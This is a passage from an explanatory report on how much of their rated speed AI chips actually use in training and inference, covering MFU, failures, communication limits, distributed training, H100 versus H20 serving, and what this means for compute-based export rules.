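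The formula also explains why MFU tends to fall as a run uses more chips. If developers add copies of the model but keep the data per step constant, each copy gets fewer micro-batches, so the idle share grows. Meta's MFU dropped from 43% to 41% when it went from 8,192 to 16,384 chips. In *MegaScale* (2024), an earlier paper from ByteDance, MFU fell from 59.1% to 55.2% as the cluster grew to 12,288 chips, and in *MegaScale-MoE* it fell from 32.5% to 27.9%.

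Pipeline stages can also be unequal. The last stage calculates the model's output and its error, which made it the slowest in Meta's pipeline, and the first stage needed the most memory. Meta removed one layer from each of these two stages.

Mixture-of-experts models are harder to balance because routing within the model determines which of its parallel blocks, or experts, process each token. The experts are usually on different chips, so if one expert gets twice the average number of tokens, its chip takes about twice as long on that layer while the other chips sit idle. CoreWeave says that models with many small experts have a much lower MFU than comparable dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and attributes this to routing and the traffic between chips. Models with a few large experts can match the MFU of dense ones.

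A low MFU can be worth accepting, though. By Zhao and colleagues' count, DeepSeek-V3 needs about a tenth as many operations per token as Llama 3.1 405B, so at a similar MFU each chip processes roughly ten times as many tokens. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) compares how much mixture-of-experts designs learn per operation and per unit of hardware time. One design with fewer active parameters learned more per operation for most of the test, but the comparison changed when the researchers divided the operations by each design's MFU to account for hardware time.

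### Checkpoints, failures and restarts

Losses within a step lower the MFU because they make the step longer. But an MFU based on step times leaves out periods when no steps are running, and it counts steps whose progress is later lost to a failure. Reflection measures these losses separately as goodput, the share of elapsed time spent on steps that remain part of the finished run. The utilization of a whole run is then roughly its average MFU times its goodput.

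The chips in a large run work in lockstep, so a single failed chip can stop all of them. To limit how much work is lost, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are complete copies of the model and the state of its training. Beam's checkpoints were 7.7 terabytes each and were saved every 250 steps. Reflection's software wrote them in the background, so saving barely slowed training, but after each failure the chips had to repeat every step since the last checkpoint.

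Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, or one every 2.8 hours. Of these, 419 were unplanned, and Meta attributed about 78% of those to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Training still occupied more than 90% of the elapsed time.

Beam's goodput was 77%. Part of the shortfall came from 1.7 days in which Reflection used the cluster for other purposes, and most of the rest came from failures. The run had to recover 103 times, and took a median of 9.7 minutes to reach the first new step. The chips typically took 34 minutes to reach 90% of their normal MFU and 50 minutes to reach 95%, and in 19 cases another crash came first. This slow recovery lowers average MFU but not goodput. For the last fifth of the steps, Reflection relaunched the run with its accumulated fixes, and goodput rose to 92%.

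Beam's totals also give a whole-run figure of 13%. Training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, at six operations per active parameter per token, with 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens. The nominal compute of 6,144 chips over 21.9 days was 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP at 2,250 teraFLOP/s per chip, the rating Reflection uses. With the higher rating for the 72-chip racks Reflection used, the figure would be between 11% and 12%.

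### Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3

Meta has published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to work out how much of its chips' rated speed the training run used. Meta's model card lists the training time as 30.84 million H100-hours, or 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the product of those two numbers is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the total Meta reports.

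| Rating used | Speed per chip | Nominal compute | Realized share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8, sparse | 3,958 teraFLOP/s | 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 9% |
| FP8, dense | 1,979 teraFLOP/s | 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 17% |
| BF16, dense | 989 teraFLOP/s | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 35% |

Meta reports its MFU against the dense BF16 rating, so the last row applies. Some US rules set a threshold at 10^26 operations. An estimate based on the largest number in the H100's data sheet would put this run at more than four times that threshold, and one based on the dense BF16 rating would still put it slightly above. The operations actually used to train the model total less than 40% of the threshold.

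The whole-run figure of 35% is lower than the 38% to 43% that Meta reports as MFU. Interruptions explain part of the gap, since an MFU of 41% for 90% of the time averages to 37%. Much of the rest probably comes from attention, which the six-operations rule omits and the standard definition of MFU includes. Nvidia's benchmark for the same model counts 2.17 × 10^16 operations for a text of 8,192 tokens, or 2.65 × 10^12 per token, which is 9% more than the rule gives. By Nvidia's count, the run performed 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP and used 38% of its nominal compute.

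DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the full training time as 2.788 million H800-hours. The chips could have performed 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP in that time at their BF16 rating, so utilization was 33%. But DeepSeek ran most of the large multiplications in FP8, which has twice the rating, and utilization measured against FP8 was 17%. An outsider who combined the FP8 rating with a utilization measured against BF16 would overstate the run's compute by a factor of two.

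DeepSeek's hours also look more like a projection than a record. The company says each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours. For 14.8 trillion tokens, that comes to exactly the 2.664 million hours it lists for the main stage of training. The speed that Zhao and colleagues measured gives almost the same total, because 14.8 trillion tokens at 272.8 billion a day take 54 days. Neither calculation allows any time for failures, so utilization over the whole run was probably somewhat lower than 33%.

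### Reported utilization since 2020

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), gives the model's training compute as 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP but doesn't report utilization. Google introduced MFU in 2022 with its PaLM model. The PaLM figure here comes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The 2021 result from Narayanan and colleagues predates the definition of MFU, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

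| Model or system | Year | Chips | Share of rated speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | not given | not given |
| Megatron-LM, 1 trillion parameters | 2021 | 3,072 GPUs | 52% |
| PaLM | 2022 | 6,144 TPUs | 46% |
| MegaScale, 175 billion parameters | 2024 | 12,288 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs | 38% to 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 2,048 GPUs | 39% |

*Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates that the training run for the first LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters used 49% of the rated speed. In May 2025 Smolaks gave 35% to 45% as the normal range for well-optimized models and called anything above 50% state of the art.

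Figures reported in 2025 and 2026 vary much more widely. Deep Ignorance reports 56% on a small cluster of 128 H100s, where there is less to coordinate. MegaScale-MoE's 28% to 32% and Beam's 21% came from mixture-of-experts models, and Beam uses less than a twentieth of its parameters for each token.

*Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss model with 70 billion parameters whose training took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP and about 6 million GPU-hours. If its chips had the H100's BF16 rating, the run used 32% of their rated speed, but the GPU-hours exclude failures and downtime. The developers estimate that a realistic run, with overheads, would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million GPU-hours, which lowers the utilization to 21%.

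These results make the common assumption that training runs at 40% of rated speed risky for recent models. Applying it to Beam's chips and dates would overstate the compute used in pretraining, the main training stage, by a factor of three.

### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Most of the time is spent generating the attempts. *RollPacker* (2025) found that generation took about 70% of the time in each training step on mathematics, coding and similar tasks, and *BatchGen* (2026) gives a range of 60% to 80%. Generation is inference, which reads the model's parameters from memory for every new token and leaves much of the arithmetic hardware unused.

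Answers also vary greatly in length. In RollPacker's tests, three quarters were no longer than about 1,100 tokens, but the longest ran to 16,000. If the developer waits for every answer before updating the model, chips that finish early sit idle. *History Rhymes* (2025) found that the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76% of the generation phase. *TIDE* (2026) describes how the chips still working also become less efficient, because each handles fewer answers at once as answers finish but must still read all its parameters for every token.

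BatchGen shortens generation by 5% to 10% by spreading the last long answers over idle chips. Reflection avoided waiting for long answers by having one group of chips update Beam while another kept generating. About 80% of the chips did inference.

Beam's reinforcement learning used about 10,500 chips for four weeks, more than twice the chip-days of its pretraining. Reflection published MFU figures for pretraining and for the stage after it, but none for reinforcement learning.

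## How moving data between chips limits large training runs

In pretraining, chips have to exchange results at every step. Adding chips gives each one less arithmetic to do, but some of the data it must exchange stays the same size. Beyond a certain number of chips, a run spends more time moving data than calculating.

### Four ways to split a training run

The simplest way to split training across chips is data parallelism. Each chip or group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch, the set of tokens used in one training step. The backward pass calculates gradients, which measure how the error depends on each parameter. Gradients differ from copy to copy, so the copies must average them before updating the parameters, or they would become different models.

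Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate the minimum data transfer this averaging requires. If N chips each hold one number and all of them need the total, collecting the sum takes at least N − 1 messages and sending it back takes another N − 1, or about two messages received per chip. So in each step, a chip must receive about twice as much data as its own gradients contain, however few tokens it has processed.

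Pipeline parallelism, the assembly-line arrangement of layers described earlier, leaves chips idle at the start and end of each step but requires little traffic between them. At each boundary between stages, the forward pass sends every token's activations (the values that represent the token inside the network) to the next stage, and the backward pass returns error signals of the same size.

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices within a layer across chips. Each chip gets only part of each result, so the chips have to combine their parts after every one or two multiplications. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, tensor parallelism requires more frequent communication than any other method, and developers use it only over very fast links such as NVLink, Nvidia's connection between chips in the same server or rack.

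Expert parallelism puts the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. Every mixture-of-experts layer then has to send each token's activations to the right expert and pass on the result.

Large runs combine these methods because the traffic from each grows with the number of pieces it creates, while the total number of chips is the product of those numbers. The training run for Falcon-180B, a model with 180 billion parameters, used 4,096 chips to hold 64 copies of the model, each split into 8 pipeline stages with 8 chips per stage.

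### Eight times the chips, three times the speed

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 million tokens per step. At six operations per parameter per token, a step takes 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Eight chips share one copy of the model, so each handles 12.5 billion parameters, whose gradients fill 25 gigabytes (GB) at two bytes each. Each chip must receive twice that amount, which takes one second over a 50 GB/s network connection.

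| | 8,192 chips | 65,536 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the model | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| Tokens per copy | 15,600 | 1,950 |
| Arithmetic per step | 2.9 s | 0.37 s |
| Gradient exchange per step | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Step time without overlap | 3.9 s | 1.4 s |
| Step time with full overlap | 2.9 s | 1.0 s |

Overlap means sending some gradients while the chip is still calculating others. With full overlap, communication adds no time to a step until the arithmetic takes less than a second, which happens at 24,000 chips. Adding more chips after that only adds idle time. At 65,536 chips, arithmetic fills 37% of the step with full overlap and 27% without it. Either way, eight times as many chips train the model slightly less than three times as fast.

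The example leaves out failures, memory limits, the delay before each message arrives, and traffic within each group of eight. For a model with 80 layers and a width of about 10,000, trained on 8,192 chips, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas give about 90 GB of traffic per chip per step for tensor parallelism. Sending this over the 50 GB/s network would take 1.8 seconds, so each group needs its own faster links. Pipeline parallelism would need only about 0.6 GB.

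A developer with 65,536 chips would probably also regroup them. If 64 chips shared each copy of the model, each chip would have an eighth as many gradients to exchange, and the exchange would take 0.13 seconds. But there would be more traffic within each group, about 100 GB per chip if the developer split every layer across all 64.

### Why the batch can't keep growing

A larger batch would also help. With 128 million tokens per step, 65,536 chips would again do 2.9 seconds of arithmetic for each second of communication. But for a fixed amount of training data, a batch eight times as large means an eighth as many steps, so each step has to improve the model eight times as much.

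Up to a point, it does. The gradients from one batch are an estimate of the best direction in which to change the parameters, and more tokens make that estimate less noisy. Once the estimate is good, further precision adds little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula from 2018 for this:

progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

At a tenth of the critical batch size, doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress made per step, from 9% to 17% of the maximum. At the critical batch size, doubling the batch raises progress per step only from 50% to 67% of the maximum, and beyond that size most of the added computation is wasted.

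*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) cites evidence that the critical batch size grows mostly with the amount of training data. In one fit reported by *Power Lines* (2025), it rises with the 0.47 power of the number of tokens, so ten times as much data allows a batch about three times as large. The critical batch size also grows during a run. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), Merrill, Arora and colleagues started training a 1-billion-parameter model with a small batch and enlarged it along the way. They reached a slightly better loss than the original run with 43% fewer steps.

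### Estimated ceilings

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built these constraints into a simulation that searches for the fastest way to split a model across a cluster. For a three-month run on eight-chip H100 servers, utilization begins to fall substantially at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. For the older A100, this happens at a slightly higher 3 × 10^28 FLOP, because arithmetic speed increased more from the A100 to the H100 than memory and network speeds did. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* implies that Grok 4, the largest training run known in October 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

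A second limit is latency, the minimum delay for an operation however little data it involves. Epoch AI's calculation assumes a batch of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and 20 training tokens per parameter. A model with 400 trillion parameters would then need two billion steps, which leaves about 4 milliseconds per step in a three-month run. Each step passes through the layers forward and backward, with two multiplications per layer each way. Those 480 multiplications must run in sequence, and at 9 microseconds each they take over 4 milliseconds. Training such a model takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, and adding chips would not allow a larger run in the same time.

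Both ceilings depend heavily on the batch size. Epoch AI finds that the first ceiling rises to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP if the critical batch size grows with the 0.47 power of the data. The second ceiling, the latency limit, grows with the square of the batch size. DeepSeek-V3 trained with batches of up to 63 million tokens, and using that number in the formula raises the latency limit about 250-fold. The ceilings are better read as estimates for particular training methods than as physical limits. Even for those methods, they are optimistic, since the simulation assumes that chips never fail and that experts always receive equal numbers of tokens.

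### Larger racks

Nvidia's GB200 racks connect 72 chips by NVLink, compared with eight in an H100 server. Epoch AI puts each rack's outside bandwidth at 28.8 terabits per second, or 50 GB/s per chip. The H100 servers in the 2024 simulation had the same bandwidth per chip, but each chip's BF16 rating has since risen 2.5-fold. The gain in communication therefore comes from the larger NVLink group. A rack could hold the 64-chip groups that cut the gradient exchange in the example to 0.13 seconds.

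In the simulation, NVLink speeds between all the chips in a cluster raise the H100's first ceiling from 2 × 10^28 to 4 × 10^29 FLOP, and also cutting latencies tenfold raises it to 5 × 10^31. A 72-chip rack would get only part of the gain from NVLink speeds. Larger racks also do not guarantee high utilization, since Reflection trained Beam on 72-chip racks and reached an MFU of 21%.

### Training across distant sites

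*Agora* (2026) points out that conventional training software assumes delays of a few microseconds and links of hundreds of gigabits per second. One way to train across several sites is to build links that are fast enough. Epoch AI sketched a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP on 3.7 million chips at 23 sites, joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber and using ordinary data parallelism. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. Each exchange would take 0.22 seconds, and processing each batch would take nearly 5 seconds. The plan relies on a batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, which is extrapolated from much smaller experiments, and assumes that each site already runs efficiently.

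The alternative is to communicate less. In DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others, then sends the difference between its starting and current parameters. The system averages these differences, applies the result to the shared model with some momentum from earlier rounds, and sends the new model back to every site. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the original experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges, cutting bandwidth 500-fold with a small loss of quality. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in pieces while training continues, which avoids peaks in traffic.

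Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured how leaving 30 steps between exchanges affects model quality. For a 10-billion-parameter model, the loss was 0.19% lower than with data parallelism when they used two copies, and 0.29% higher with four. Adding copies raises the loss, but by less in larger models. With eight copies, the loss was 3.9% higher than with data parallelism for a 35-million-parameter model and 1.1% higher for one with 2.4 billion. In their simulation of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, keeping chips busy half the time required a bandwidth of 126.5 gigabits per second with data parallelism and 2 gigabits per second with 100 steps between exchanges.

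DiLoCo still made every site wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement by letting the shared model absorb updates from whichever sites are ready. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, a chip failed somewhere every 26 seconds. With the chips split into eight separate groups, the cluster did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for data parallelism that could continue without failed chips. Test scores were about the same for models of up to 9 billion parameters. The method also worked with two generations of Google's TPUs in one run.

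Google has also tried it between real data centers. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In simulations with eight data centers, the required bandwidth fell from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest model in these results, a 72-billion-parameter model trained on 1.1 trillion tokens over the ordinary internet. Participants were rewarded for contributing chips. Up to 20 took part at a time, typically with eight B200s each. Every 30 steps, each participant sent only the 64 largest parameter changes in every block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This required 146 times less data than sending every change in 32 bits. Participants kept what they hadn't sent and added it to later rounds.

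Each round had 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were in the computing phase 94.5% of the time. MFU would have been much lower, at about 22% of the BF16 rating for eight B200s, as estimated from the batch size and round length. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as many tokens, but it did worse on several other tests. The training data differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of communicating less.

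That penalty probably rises with the number of participants. Epoch AI estimates from Charles and colleagues' results that training eight copies instead of one is like losing a third of the compute, and that training 10,000 might take six times as much compute as a centralized run. *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026) reports a method in which each copy exchanges small updates with more of the others, which limits the loss of quality as the number of copies grows.

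### The same chips, different training capacity

In the worked example, increasing the number of chips from 8,192 to 65,536 makes training about three times as fast with groups of eight chips, and could make it nearly eight times as fast with groups of 64 on fast enough links. The total rated speed is the same in both cases. US export rules at first limited the speed of a chip's links as well as its arithmetic, but a limit on links is somewhat less effective when software needs less communication.

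Forecasters face a similar problem if they treat the largest single site as the limit on a training run. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across connected data centers, according to *FoMoE* (2026), and low-communication methods could make use of older chips and distant sites that a forecast left out. A count of operations includes the work done at every site, but it can overstate how much that work improved the model. Epoch AI estimates that 10^25 FLOP spread across eight DiLoCo copies would improve a model as much as about 7 × 10^24 FLOP in an ordinary run.

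So far, this matters most for companies that own several large sites. Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what Grok 4 took. Epoch AI thinks bandwidth probably won't stop internet-based runs from growing much larger, but doubts that their organizers can gather enough chips to catch up with the largest developers this decade.

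## Why inference runs far below the rated speed

A training step processes millions of tokens together, so a chip can use each parameter many times after reading it from memory. Inference allows less of this reuse, and the amount differs between its two phases. During prefill, the model processes the prompt. All of the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip reads each parameter once and applies it to every token. During decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to read the parameters again for every new token.

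A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB in BF16. Nvidia gives the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading the whole model to generate one token takes 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for that token, 1.6 × 10^10 FLOP, would take 0.016 milliseconds at the chip's rated 989 teraFLOP/s. With one user, the arithmetic units are busy about 0.3% of the time.

In *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026) measured both phases on a version of the H100 with slightly slower arithmetic and faster memory. In the large matrix multiplications, the chip's activity counter averaged 92% of its maximum when processing new prompts and 7.9% when generating answers for one to eight users. Even 7.9% overstates the useful work, because the chip's BF16 instruction multiplies 64 rows at a time and each user supplies only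 one. With one user, the other 63 rows are zeros, which the counter still counts as work. In one operation of Meta's Llama 3 8B, the counter read 6.9% when useful arithmetic was about 0.11% of the chip's rated speed.

Chips can also run far below their rated speed when processing prompts. Chat services save their results for the earlier part of a conversation, so only the newest tokens need processing. When Siavashi and colleagues reused nearly all of a prompt this way, the chip's average activity fell from 92% to 23%. Reusing saved results makes the reply faster but leaves the chip too few tokens to process together.

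### Operations per byte

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it reads from or writes to memory. The roofline model uses it to estimate the highest speed a program can reach on a given chip. *RooflineBench* (2026) states the rule as a minimum of two limits:

attainable speed = the lesser of peak throughput and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

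In BF16, each parameter takes up two bytes and needs two operations per token, so the intensity is roughly the number of tokens processed each time the chip reads the parameters. It is 1 when the chip generates an answer for one user, 32 when it generates answers for 32 users at once, and about 2,000 when it processes a 2,000-token prompt.

Attainable speed rises linearly with intensity until it reaches the chip's peak, then stays flat. On the H100, it levels off at 295 operations per byte (989 teraFLOP/s / 3.35 TB/s). According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), this point is higher for the H100 than for the A100, so memory limits the H100 over a wider range of work.

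### The H100 and the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for sale to China under US export rules. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Together with SGLang*, list its BF16 rating as 148 teraFLOP/s, 15% of the H100's, and its memory bandwidth as 4.0 TB/s, which is 19% higher. It reaches its peak at only 37 operations per byte. The roofline gives these ceilings for writing answers in BF16:

| Users served together | H100, teraFLOP/s | H20, teraFLOP/s |
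|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 (0.3% of rating) | 4.0 (2.7%) |
| 32 | 107 (11%) | 128 (86%) |
| 44 | 147 (15%) | 148 (100%) |
| 128 | 429 (43%) | 148 (100%) |
| 300 | 989 (100%) | 148 (100%) |

The H20 is faster than the H100 when serving up to about 44 users. Beyond that, the H20's arithmetic units are fully used, and the H100 becomes faster, eventually 6.7 times as fast. The H100 is nearly always faster at processing prompts. Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, calculates that 16 H20s running at half their rated speed would need at least 256 milliseconds to process an 8,000-token prompt for a large DeepSeek model, compared with 38 milliseconds for 16 H100s.

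Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in November, before the H20 went on sale, that one of Nvidia's new chips for China would beat the H100 by more than 20% at running language models. A limit on rated speed slows training and prompt processing much more than it slows writing answers.

A comparison with a much newer chip shows the same pattern. *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), from LMSYS, which publishes work on the open inference software SGLang, compares an H20 with enlarged memory to the B300. In the number formats each chip used, the B300 had about 45.6 times the rated speed and 1.67 times the memory bandwidth. With one user, eight H20s reached 271 tokens per second at best, while B300s reached a reported 384, only 1.42 times as many. The H20 software had been heavily tuned for this model, which may partly explain why the gap was so small.

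Chips serving a single user often fall short of the roofline too. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) compared the measured time per token with the time needed to read the model and its context at full memory bandwidth. Liu cites its result for high-bandwidth chips as about 27% of the possible speed and attributes the shortfall to the delay in launching each small program on the chip. For an H100, 27% of the 0.3% ceiling is about 0.1% of the rating. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) measured a matching MFU of 0.1% on an H100 running an audio-language model with requests handled one after another, and 10% with many handled together.

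### Stored context

The table above assumes that the chip reads only parameters. To write each token, the chip must also read attention's intermediate results for every earlier token in the conversation. It keeps these results in memory, in what is called the KV cache, to avoid recalculating them. Users share the parameters, but each has a separate cache, so the amount of cached data to read grows with the number of users.

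Based on its dimensions, Llama 3 8B stores about 131 kilobytes of context per token in BF16, or 1.05 GB for a user with 8,000 tokens. With 32 such users, an H100 reads 34 GB of context and 16 GB of parameters for every step, which takes 14.8 milliseconds, compared with 4.8 for the parameters alone. This lowers the H100's ceiling from 107 to about 44 teraFLOP/s, even counting the arithmetic for attention. When Siavashi and colleagues tested this model with contexts of about that length, 32 users together received only 3.6 times as many tokens per second as one user.

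Adding users can't fully solve the problem. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) explains that when users have separate contexts, arithmetic intensity has an upper bound no matter how many of them share the chip, and the bound falls as contexts grow. For Llama 3 8B with 8,000-token contexts, the bound is about 19 operations per byte, which would limit an H100 to 65 teraFLOP/s. At that context length, the H20 would stay faster than the H100 at any number of users. The H100 could overtake it only with contexts shorter than about 3,000 tokens. Memory would run out before the chip reached the bound, since an 80 GB chip can hold at most 61 contexts of 8,000 tokens alongside the model.

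### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models need far more users to reach the same intensity, because different tokens go to different experts. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) notes that the number of parameters the chips must read grows almost in proportion to the number of requests, until they are reading nearly the whole model. If routing is even, Liu gives the expected share of experts in use as

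share of experts read = 1 − (1 − experts per token / total experts)^users

DeepSeek's V3 family sends each token to 8 of 256 experts in most layers. By the formula, tokens from 64 users together use 87% of those experts at each step, so the chips read most of the model's 671 billion parameters even though each token uses only 37 billion. A dense model would keep the H20's arithmetic units full at 37 users. Liu calculates that the DeepSeek model would need about 670 users if the chips only had to read and apply parameters, or about 225 if they also had to do the attention arithmetic.

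Whether a deployment can serve that many people depends on how it divides the model. Sixteen H20s could hold 8,000-token contexts for only about 70 users if each chip kept a copy of every context, but for about 644 if each context stayed on one chip. The second layout is slower for a lone user, with a limit of 85 tokens per second instead of 205. Liu calculated these figures from the chips' specifications and from measured communication delays, but had not yet checked them against a running system.

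### Guessing ahead and separating the phases

Speculative decoding lets a chip generate more than one token each time it reads the model's parameters. A small, fast model, or an extra layer in the main one, predicts the next few tokens. The main model then checks them all in a single pass, much as it would process a short prompt, and keeps those before the first wrong one. The chip does more arithmetic in total, but when it serves few users, it does this work on arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle.

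Zhang and colleagues, who run DeepSeek-R1 on H20s at the Chinese company Ant Group, found that with one user per chip, a longer guess raised the average number of tokens per pass from about 1.8 to about 3 and output from 43 to 52 tokens per second. With 32 users per chip, the same change cut output from 675 to 554 tokens per second, because the arithmetic units were already busy and checking wrong guesses took time from useful work.

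Many large services also run the two phases on separate chips. One group processes prompts and sends the stored context to another group, which generates the answers. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), keeping the transfer on its own network stops new prompts from interrupting answers in progress. Separating the phases also lets operators choose different hardware for each. LMSYS used H20s with 96 GB of memory for prompts and the 141 GB version for answers, because memory limits how many users the answering chips can serve at once. An operator with both H100s and H20s could use the H100s for prompts.

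### Measured speeds in 2025 and 2026

Companies that serve models usually publish tokens per second instead of utilization. DeepSeek-R1 is the easiest model to compare because many groups have run it. It uses 37 billion parameters per token, so each token takes about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP, not counting attention. Multiplying that by tokens per second gives the realized speed.

The table's H800 figure comes from DeepSeek's own service, and the H20 figure comes from Zhang and colleagues. The H100 figure is from LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), and the B200 figure, for a 72-chip rack, is from LMSYS's *SGLang and NVIDIA Accelerating SemiAnalysis InferenceMAX and GB200 Together* (2025). For the B300, StorageReview lists Nvidia's 2026 results on 288 chips in MLPerf, an industry benchmark. MLPerf's offline test supplies all requests at once,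 while its server test sends them over time and limits how long each may take.

| Chip | Answer tokens per second per chip | TeraFLOP/s, without attention | Share of dense rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 1,850 | 137 | 7% of FP8 |
| H100 | 2,790 | 206 | 10% of FP8 |
| H20 | 714 | 53 | 18% of FP8 |
| B200 | 13,000 | 962 | 10% of FP4 |
| B300, MLPerf offline | 8,660 | 641 | 4% of FP4 |
| B300, MLPerf server | 5,400 | 400 | 3% of FP4 |

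The shares are low estimates. Liu's figures imply that attention in DeepSeek's models adds about as much arithmetic as the shares already count at 4,000 tokens of context, and twice as much at 8,000. The MLPerf chips also processed the prompts, which separate chips did in the other rows. The B300 shares assume FP4 arithmetic throughout and would be three times as high if measured against the FP8 rating. Even with generous corrections, most of these systems use well under a third of their rated speed.

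*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* reports that DeepSeek's service processed 4,026 new prompt tokens per second on each H800. That works out to about 15% of the chip's FP8 rating, twice the share for generating answers.

The H20 leads in the table for 32 users, but it was slower than the H100 in these deployments. An eight-chip H100 server in the LMSYS test produced 22,300 answer tokens per second, and Ant Group's H20 servers produced 5,700. The H100s were 3.9 times as fast, well below the 6.7-fold difference in ratings, even though they had the advantage of prompts about half as long. DeepSeek's models compress their stored context, so a large service can put enough users on each chip to use the H100's greater arithmetic capacity.

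Speed per chip depends heavily on how fast each user expects the answer. Serving more users at once raises the chip's total output but slows each user's answer. Ant Group sells three levels of service, and its H20s produce 714 tokens per second when each token may take up to 70 milliseconds, but only 423 when the limit is 30 milliseconds. In SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300*, a benchmark page from a chip research firm, a B300 handled 1,779 tokens per second, prompts included, when each user received 50 tokens per second, compared with a peak of 15,868 across all the setups tested. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* lists corresponding figures of 74 and 1,376 for the H100.

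Software also makes a large difference. Nvidia reports that output in the MLPerf server test rose by up to 2.7 times in six months on the same type of rack. A faster number format may help much less than its rating suggests. In *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025), an H100 serving 64 requests with Llama 3.1 8B generated answers less than 25% faster in FP8 than in BF16, although FP8 doubles the chip's rated speed and halves the size of the parameters. Intel's Gaudi 2, which has a much lower peak speed, came close to the H100's speed in the same test.

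Chip counts are therefore a poor guide to how much inference a company can provide. The amount also depends on the model, the length of its contexts and how long users will wait, and changing the acceptable wait alone can change it tenfold.

### Slow generation in reinforcement learning

These low speeds also slow reinforcement learning, which spends most of its time generating answers, especially when the answers are long. *History Rhymes* found that generation took 84% of the time on coding tasks and 91% on mathematics with a limit of 16,000 tokens per answer. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, the share passed 95%.

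Much of that time goes to the few longest answers. In *BatchGen*'s records, the final eight or fewer answers, each longer than 40,000 tokens, took up 30% to 80% of generation time. They left at most one active answer for every two chips, so those chips ran at the very bottom of the roofline. *TIDE* puts the loss from idle and inefficient chips at 17% to 40% of all chip-hours in each step. That loss is relative to the best speed generation could have reached, which is itself far below the rated speed.

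Suppose generation takes 80% of a run's time at 7% utilization, DeepSeek's figure for answers, and parameter updates take the rest at 35%. Average utilization is then about 13%, roughly a third of the usual 40% assumption. Developers are trying to close this gap. *CTRL* (2026) runs generation and parameter updates side by side on every GPU, since generation mostly needs memory bandwidth while updates mostly need arithmetic.

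## Rules that limit chips and data centers by rated speed

US export controls score each chip by its rated speed, so a chip gets the same score whether it runs at 40% of its peak while training models or at 7% while generating answers. Since November 2026, the US has used the same score to limit how much computing power data centers abroad can provide to Chinese companies without a license.

### Total processing performance

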